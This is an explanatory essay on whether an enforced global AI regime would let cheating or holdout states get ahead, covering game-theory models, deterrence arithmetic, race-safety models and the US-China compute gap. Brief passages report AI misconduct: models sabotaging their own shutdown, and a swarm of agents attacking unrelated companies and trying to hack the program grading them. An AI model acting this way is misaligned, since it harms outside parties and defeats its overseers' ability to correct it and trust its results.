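# Would an Enforced Global AI Regime Put the Worst Actors Ahead?

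## The objection and what it assumes

An enforced global AI regime is a set of worldwide limits on developing artificial intelligence, backed by inspection and by penalties for states that break or refuse them. Such proposals entered mainstream politics during 2026, as AI systems took over more of the building of their successors and some attacked outside companies' computers without anyone asking them to. A common objection is that careful governments and companies would keep to the limits while ruthless ones carried on, leaving the most powerful technology in the world in the worst hands. People who want to prepare for a slowdown worry about this too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) sets five tests for any intervention, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious labs and countries.

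### Chips, training and the two countries that matter most

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. A company makes one through a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process text, code and other data for weeks or months. The chips adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well at the tasks the developer sets. The weights are stored in a file, which a thief can copy. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it takes the same kind of chips. Compute is the processing power used for training and inference. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of calculations (FLOP), and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia.

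More compute has generally meant a better model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. Anthropic is the American developer of the Claude models and so a rival of the Chinese labs the paper discusses. The other main source of gains is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Such progress makes any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, a developer who stayed under the limit could after three years build what had once taken eight times as much compute. But finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips, which is why Anthropic treats algorithmic progress as a multiplier of compute and not a substitute for it.

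The United States and China hold most of the world's AI chips. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times that names no source for its figures, puts the United States' share of AI compute at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) cites a White House report that gives a nearly identical American share, 74 per cent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover about nine tenths of the total. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI. China's weak point is chip manufacturing. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total processing performance, so much of China's 15 per cent presumably runs on foreign chips.

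Most designs for a regime start with advanced chips, because they are physical, costly and hard to make. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* sketches a mild version, in which the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and slow the training of new models, while existing models kept serving users. The two governments would agree in advance which dangers would trigger the pause and which methods of control they would need to see before lifting it. Stricter designs would cap training runs worldwide. One example is the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone.

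### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. A regime slows those who obey it.
2. Some actors will not obey, because they cheat or because they never join.
3. The others cannot find these actors, or cannot stop them, in time.
4. The lead that the disobedient gain is decisive.
5. Therefore the regime leaves the world worse off than it would have been without one.

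Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, defend something close to the whole chain. American firms would comply, they argue, because the rule of law stands behind a treaty once the United States has signed it. The Chinese Communist Party would see to it that Chinese firms did not. China has a further motive in that it is behind, so a rule that holds everyone back while China quietly speeds up is a net gain for Beijing. As for the third premise, they consider real verification almost impossible. Within a single day the same model can serve a lawyer, an email fraudster and a protein designer, and an inspector who counted the equipment would find nothing changed. (By the authors' own note, Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

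The example shows that inspectors would struggle to police how people use a model. A regime that limits training would instead have to count chips and find out what they are being used for. Dodge and Hochberg argue that this would fail too, because computing time, weights and engineers cannot readily be inspected or capped. Yet they also propose strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips already in circulation, which nobody can enforce without knowing roughly where the chips are. The two positions are partly compatible, since an exporter can refuse a sale without Beijing's consent, while an inspector needs that consent to enter a site. Still, anyone who believes that governments could keep chips from China has accepted that they could do part of what verification requires.

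The third and fourth premises also contain vague terms. In the third, "in time" depends on the response window, the period between the start of a rival's secret advance and the moment it becomes decisive. A regime that takes a year to find a hidden data centre works well if the project inside needs three years, but fails if it needs six months. In the fourth, "decisive" is a strong word for a lead in a field where followers have usually caught up. Such a lead is more plausible if AI comes to automate AI research, because a small advantage could then compound. Anthropic expects this to happen, with compute leading to better methods and then to a durable lead.

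The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because it compares a world with the regime to one without it, and the premises describe only the first. Without a regime, the ruthless also build AI, openly and with all the chips they can get, and the careful race against them with less time for safety work. Dodge and Hochberg compare the regime with a future in which the United States goes as fast as possible and stays ahead. They mention experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, but they never count the danger of losing control of such systems as a drawback of going fast. Someone who thinks that danger is small can accept the conclusion almost at once, but someone who thinks it is large needs to know how much the regime reduces it before agreeing that a cheat's advantage outweighs that reduction.

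### Three meanings of "worst actor"

The phrase "worst actor" can mean the actor most willing to break rules, the one least careful about accidents, or the one most ready to use AI to dominate others. Many Western writers assume that China is all three, and Anthropic's paper presents evidence on each point.

Anthropic reports that Chinese labs exploit loopholes in American export controls and carry out large-scale distillation, which means collecting a rival model's outputs in bulk and training one's own model on them. But Beijing never accepted the export controls, so evading them shows little about how China would treat a limit it had signed. China's record under trade agreements, which Dodge and Hochberg bring up, is more relevant.

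One sign of carelessness is that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre also found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), against 8 per cent for American reference models. Those percentages measure how easily a criminal can misuse a model, and are much weaker evidence of whether its developer might lose control of it. The most alarming loss-of-control case of 2026 was American. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He adds that similar,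 less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Because no international agreement existed, a developer could be careless without breaking one.

The third meaning, wanting to dominate others, is also distinct from the rest. Anthropic points to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as a sign of what the Chinese state would do with stronger AI. But a government that wants to use AI to control people has a strong reason to make sure it can control the AI. A state that refuses to sign and then uses its AI to coerce its neighbours has broken no promise. And a government with no wish to attack anyone might secretly keep a small, scrupulously tested project in case others cheat. Which states count as would-be dominators also depends on who is judging. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to hold "escalation dominance" in AI weapons, which a reader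 in Beijing would see as an attempt to dominate.

The objection assumes that rule-breakers are also careless or domineering, because its second premise concerns rule-breakers while the harm in its conclusion comes from careless or domineering actors. If the most likely cheat is a frightened and careful state, the regime may fail as a treaty without producing the disaster that the objection predicts. If the most likely cheat is careless, an accident in a hidden laboratory would be enough to cause the disaster, even without any ambition to dominate.

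### Five cases that the debate runs together

In the first case, one country stops alone. Nobody else has promised anything, so there is no cheating to detect. The outcome depends on how far ahead that country was and how quickly the others catch up without a leader to copy.

A coalition may also stop while others stay out. Amodei's plan for limits agreed among democratic countries would create this situation if China did not join. These holdouts build openly, and the question is whether the coalition can slow them, mainly by withholding chips.

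When a signatory cheats by running a covert project, enforcement depends entirely on detection. That signatory also works under tighter constraints than any other disobedient actor, because it has to hide every chip, engineer and megawatt the project uses.

An agreement can collapse after several years even if nobody cheated. A new government might withdraw, or a crisis elsewhere might end cooperation. The race would then resume from each side's current position, with better methods than before and perhaps a narrower gap between them.

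Finally, a ruthless actor may gain control of the regime itself. This version of the objection does not depend on premises two and three, because the danger comes from the enforcing body. Hostile critics in both the United States and China fear some form of it. Dodge and Hochberg see Beijing's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to write the rules. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks who would staff an international committee on the pace of AI, and expects it to be the same company insiders who want one. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance.

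Evidence about a unilateral American pause is often of little use in judging an enforced global one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by six or seven months. That gap matters a great deal if America stops alone, but we can infer little from it about a covert project with a hundredth of the chips and no new American models to learn from.

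### Who wants what in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare the means of slowing down and were not yet calling for a slowdown. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

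President Trump took the other side. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his first essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails, without naming any, and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, suspected "regulatory capture", the use of rules by established firms to hold back newer ones. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told the labs to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. That advice assumes it is practical for a lab to stop while its rivals continue, which the signatories deny. The White House has since taken steps, however, towards a hotline with China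 for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping the democracies ahead. His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He accepts a good deal of the objection. Kumari reports him as arguing that Chinese projects could move ahead if American firms slowed by more than their lead, and that the incentive to defect from a broad agreement to limit progress could be enormous. He therefore asks for either strong verification or agreements narrow enough that a breach would bring no existential military advantage. In terms of the objection's premises,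 a narrow agreement does not try to prevent disobedience, only to ensure that the gains from it are not decisive. To leave room for pacing, he also wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, finds an unresolved tension in this plan because it would have the United States slow down and pull further ahead of China at the same time.

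MIRI wants development to stop. Its president, Nate Soares, called the employees' statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft, in a response that thezvi reprints. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. On this view, it hardly matters who wins the race, because nobody would control what they had built. That weakens the claim that a race is the safer choice, but it makes secret cheating more frightening, since a single successful cheat could end humanity.

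The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a joint regime with China and has published a design for one, Plan A. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an international deal is probably necessary. If China is determined to race no matter what it is offered, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

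Supporters of such a deal complain that critics argue against a different proposal. The dialogue in Astral Codex Ten satirizes this. One speaker keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause, and the other keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the world to China. The dialogue quotes the campaign group PauseAI, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, who all want other major powers to stop too, and challenges critics to name anyone who demands that America stop alone.

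The complaint is mostly fair, but some proposals do involve acting alone. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and negotiate afterwards, so the pause would be unilateral while the talks lasted. ChinaTalk's author also thinks the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily needing an agreement. And some critics who speak of unilateral restraint understand the proposal correctly. The Dossier writer calls the employees' plan "unilateral technological disarmament" but knows that it is international. He argues that nobody could check China's compliance, so a pact binding two countries on paper would slow only one. That argument uses the second and third premises, and its strength depends on the evidence about whether China would cheat and whether anyone would notice.

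## Who has a reason to cheat

A government that has signed an AI agreement may break it because it wants the lead or because it fears that its rival is already cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models these motives as two different basic games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept the agreement. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. (The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together but catch only a rabbit alone.)

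### Temptation and fear

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that a single comparison determines which game two countries are playing. In its model, one of the two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents the danger of misuse, war or losing control of the system.

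Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, while one that accelerates alone comes first nine times in ten. With a shared cost of 10, the expected payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (Country 1's payoff stands first in each cell):

| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 60, 60 | 18, 82 |
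| Country 1 accelerates | 82, 18 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 gets 82 instead of 60 by accelerating against a restrained rival, and 50 instead of 18 against an accelerating one. The same holds for Country 2, so both accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60. A shared cost of 50, with everything else unchanged, produces an assurance game:

| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 accelerates |
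|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 60, 60 | −22, 42 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 42, −22 | 10, 10 |

If Country 2 holds back, accelerating now lowers Country 1's payoff from 60 to 42, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. But if Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 does better to accelerate too, because its payoff is then 10 rather than −22.

The gain from accelerating alone is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between first and second place, here 0.4 × 80, or 32. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 32 and an assurance game if it is above 32. A smaller prize for coming first would therefore help an agreement, as would a greater danger.

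Even in the assurance game, a country needs some confidence in its rival before it holds back. In this model, the required confidence is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, 32/50, so Country 1 should hold back only if it thinks Country 2 is at least 64 per cent likely to do the same. A government that is less sure will cheat out of fear, though it would much rather both sides complied.

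*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, defines the boundary between the games by the probability of disaster. A country that builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) while its rival holds back has a probability q of losing control of it. The country gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, so the expected value of building is (1 − q)W − qD. The value of mutual restraint is zero. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if q is below W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

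The post answers Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the safety movement's own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The 50 per cent figure is too high for anyone who thinks the harm of extinction outweighs the benefit of victory. But Ash is right about how exposed a state that holds back would be, and in an assurance game that exposure is the reason to cheat. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader's private stakes may also differ from the nation's, since rapid progress could decide whether that leader dies of old age.

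Other work supports the view that a serious enough danger changes states' incentives. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Others favour a race on these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it would bring a high risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so the problem is one of trust. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

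An agreement that is easy to keep while AGI looks distant may also become very tempting to break when AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and ordinary AI progress brings smaller returns until it does. In the first table, accelerating alone gains 22. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint can hold as long as the steady pace earns about 1.2 more per round than acceleration does. If the chance is 50 per cent, the steady pace must earn 22 more per round.

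Two leading executives have described their situation as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and model two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they choose to stop for good. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Both stop at a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if they learn this too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing.

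Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Below a certain level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would otherwise have stopped together. Enough suspicion therefore has the same effect as the ruthless competitor in the objection. Faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

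A later model by the same economists gives more reason for hope. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, and disaster is possible only while the leading system is more advanced than safety research can handle. At low risk the firms race. At moderate risk either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high risk racing forever is no longer stable. A firm can then risk pausing first, because its rival also wants to avoid the disaster. Restraint is harder when capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Both models concern profit-seeking firms, though the economists think the models may apply to the United States and China.

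### How much detection deters a cheat

Inspection can change a state's choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let C be the value to a state of complying, B the value of cheating undetected, and L the value of cheating and being caught. Let p be the chance that the other parties catch the cheat within the response window. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)B + pL on average. The state complies if C is at least that much, which rearranges to:

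p ≥ (B − C)/(B − L)

If B = 100, C = 70 and L = 20, the state complies when p is at least 30/80, or 0.375. Inspectors therefore do not need to catch most cheats, because a state that cheats risks losing 50 points to gain 30. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative and do not estimate any real government's interests.

Now suppose the state sees a 20 per cent chance that its undetected project ends in a disaster worth 0. Undetected cheating falls in value to 80, and the necessary chance of detection to 10/60, or about 0.17. The more dangerous a state believes its own project to be, the less inspection it takes to deter it:

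| Chance of disaster the state expects | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 95 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 90 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 80 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 70 | 0 |

If inspectors have one chance in four of catching a covert project in time, they deter every state that puts the risk of disaster above about 13 per cent. The states still tempted think their projects are nearly safe. Some of them may be right, because they have taken unusual care. But when several governments estimate the same danger, the lowest estimate is more likely than the others to be too low, so the governments that go ahead will tend to be those that most underestimate it. This is the selection effect behind the objection, and MIRI's governance team accepts that an agreement that only some countries joined would have much the same effect.

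However, the effect depends on weak detection. In this example, a 40 per cent chance of being caught deters even a state that sees no danger. No state then has a reason to cheat, unless some government assigns the variables different values.

Some governments surely would. One that expected AI to let it dominate its rivals might put B at 200, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise to 130/180, or 0.72. A state that the agreement froze in second place might put C at 50, which would raise the needed chance to 0.63. The other parties can change the values too. MIRI proposes to reward members with access to the coalition's computing clusters, which raises C, and to punish prohibited projects with trade restrictions and sabotage, which lowers L. Starting from the original numbers, raising C by ten points cuts the needed chance of detection to 0.25, while lowering L by ten points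 cuts it only to 0.33.

A state that suspects its rival of cheating is harder to deter. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a covert project. If the rival does, complying is worth only 10 and undetected cheating only 50. The average value of complying falls to 52 and that of undetected cheating to 85, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.375 to 0.51. Good inspection therefore makes a state's own cheating riskier and gives it less reason to suspect its rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a fuller game of this kind, in which monitoring must deter secret advances and its cost limits what the parties will accept.

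### What competition does to safety

A country in a race also decides how carefully to build. Much of the later work on this choice builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

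Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, the teams are so close in capability that skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

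A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but its project is more likely to fail if it does win. Each team cuts until these effects balance. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a large margin can therefore be careful, while one with a close rival cuts precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting further.

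The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Information adds danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worth the risk. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

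Every team in this model has the same values, and some become reckless only because a rival is close. That complicates the objection, since a covert project far ahead of everyone who complies has no competitor to make it skimp on safety. But the project still has a reason to hurry because inspectors may find it, a risk the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the leader wins. If one state leads by half a point after subtracting its safety level, it wins 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95 per cent of the time at 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases a state's chance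 of winning.

The effect of information also depends on how much luck matters. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Their example of the harm secrecy can do is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

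Inspections under an AI agreement would reveal much about each side's capabilities. On this model, that should calm the parties while the route to powerful AI is uncertain, but could alarm them late in the race if it showed they were nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and developers know how resources turn into results. That description fits frontier AI better in 2026 than it did when they published their paper and could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away.

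The same paper examines states that mind a disaster less than others do. Such a state makes an open race more dangerous by taking less care itself and by leading its more cautious rival to take less care too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be like this because democracies try harder to limit casualties in war, but for AI this is an assumption, not a finding.

### Would a leader who understood the danger cheat?

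Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an informed government would want to race. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building a superintelligence with present methods would be suicide, so a leader who understood this would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They say that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons illegally, has never used them because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. They think people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

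The argument works for a leader who shares their belief that disaster is nearly certain, because that leader puts almost no value on undetected cheating and needs no inspector. But with the illustrative numbers above, deterring a leader who sees odds of 95 to 5 still takes a one-in-three chance of detection, hardly lower than for a leader who sees no danger. The North Korean example also counts partly against the argument, because that government did break the rule against building the weapon, and with superintelligence the rule against building is the one that matters.

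Few people in power appear to hold beliefs as strong as those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he is thinking mainly about the prize. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Xi Jinping has mentioned losing control of AI in a speech, though the post's author is unsure what to make of that. A 10 per cent risk is enough for an assurance game if a leader thinks disaster would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. It is not enough in the deterrence example, which sets the value of disaster at 0, only 20 points below being caught.

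Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, wrote in 2024 that leaders who come to take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that military and economic predominance is at stake. If that realisation doubles B to 200, a leader who expects a 20 per cent chance of disaster still needs a 64 per cent chance of detection to be deterred. Better understanding makes cheating less attractive only if leaders' fear of disaster grows faster than the prize they expect.

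Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders may never be convinced, so they call for monitoring, and for military force if nothing else stops a project. If major powers regard superintelligence as a threat to their lives, a leader caught cheating would face a much worse result. For the 95-to-5 leader, lowering L from 20 to −100 reduces the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 0.33 to 0.13, provided the leader believes the threat.

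Even if every state agreed about the danger, their incentives would differ, because some are ahead in the race and others are behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that consider losing control equally bad, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes all and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both choose the same policy, the paper's formulas imply that the leader pauses, even against a racing laggard, once it considers losing control about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which is the objection's scenario, even though the two do not differ in character or belief. Above 3.6 both pause. Hostility also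 matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once. Participants knew that each unsafe choice raised their chance of suffering a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90 per cent, and no less often than when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was whether their opponent had just chosen unsafe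 development. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less robust and came from an unplanned analysis. The setback fell only on the person who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about leaders who fear extinction. It is better evidence about fear of a rival, since participants who knew the danger still raced when they saw their opponent doing so.

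## What happens when only the careful stop

If one country stops alone, or a coalition leaves capable states outside, the worst actors can get ahead without cheating. Nearly all the evidence on how quickly outsiders would catch up, and how fast they could advance after that, is about the United States and China.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the gap between Chinese and American models with an index that combines benchmark results into a single score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts how long ago the best American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

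That series runs to December 2025, and estimates from 2026 fall on both sides of its average. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3 8 Max* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and compared it to the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint American and British assessment that placed it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. By November the gap seemed to be widening again, perhaps to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The US government had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and American labs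 had made their models harder to copy.

All these figures depend on benchmarks, which companies can train their models to do well on, and most also depend on release dates. American labs often keep their strongest models unreleased for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the adjustment is its author's judgement.

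A gap of a few months also means a large difference in capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's.

### What China gets from the leader

The lag measures how long ago American models were where Chinese models are now, which may differ from how long Chinese labs would take to cover the same distance alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most careful attempt to separate the two. According to ChinaTalk, IFP began with the finding that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese labs rent abroad. It calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability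 that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated from the few published experiments on distillation that copying American models' outputs lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. The figures fit a rule that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. Under that rule, 16 times the compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, and four times the compute (two doublings) is worth 6.5 months.

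Both halves of the estimate are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, whereas IFP's rule would make it about 11 months. The evidence on distillation is weaker still. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The gain was large, but the small model started out weak, so the result is weak evidence of how much a near-frontier model would learn. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Saif Khan, a former US official, agrees that the gap could almost double without distillation. However, his think tank is affiliated with IFP, so his figure may not be independent. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*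 objects that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations.

Distillation is attractive because American labs now spend more than half their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and training strengthens the ones that work. A rival that collects the finished model's answers gets much of the benefit without having to run the failed attempts. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one firm has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

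Followers also save money without copying outputs. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in each other's slipstream. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data for perhaps a tenth of the price and skip research that a competitor has already shown to be a dead end. Followers also learn from stolen secrets and gossip at parties. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such spillovers are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would move on in the meantime. The Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could simply copy.

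American labs are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect programming skill, because customers can still see the model's code and actions, and a copier can test whether the code works. If AI systems come to do most AI research, programming is the skill a follower will most want.

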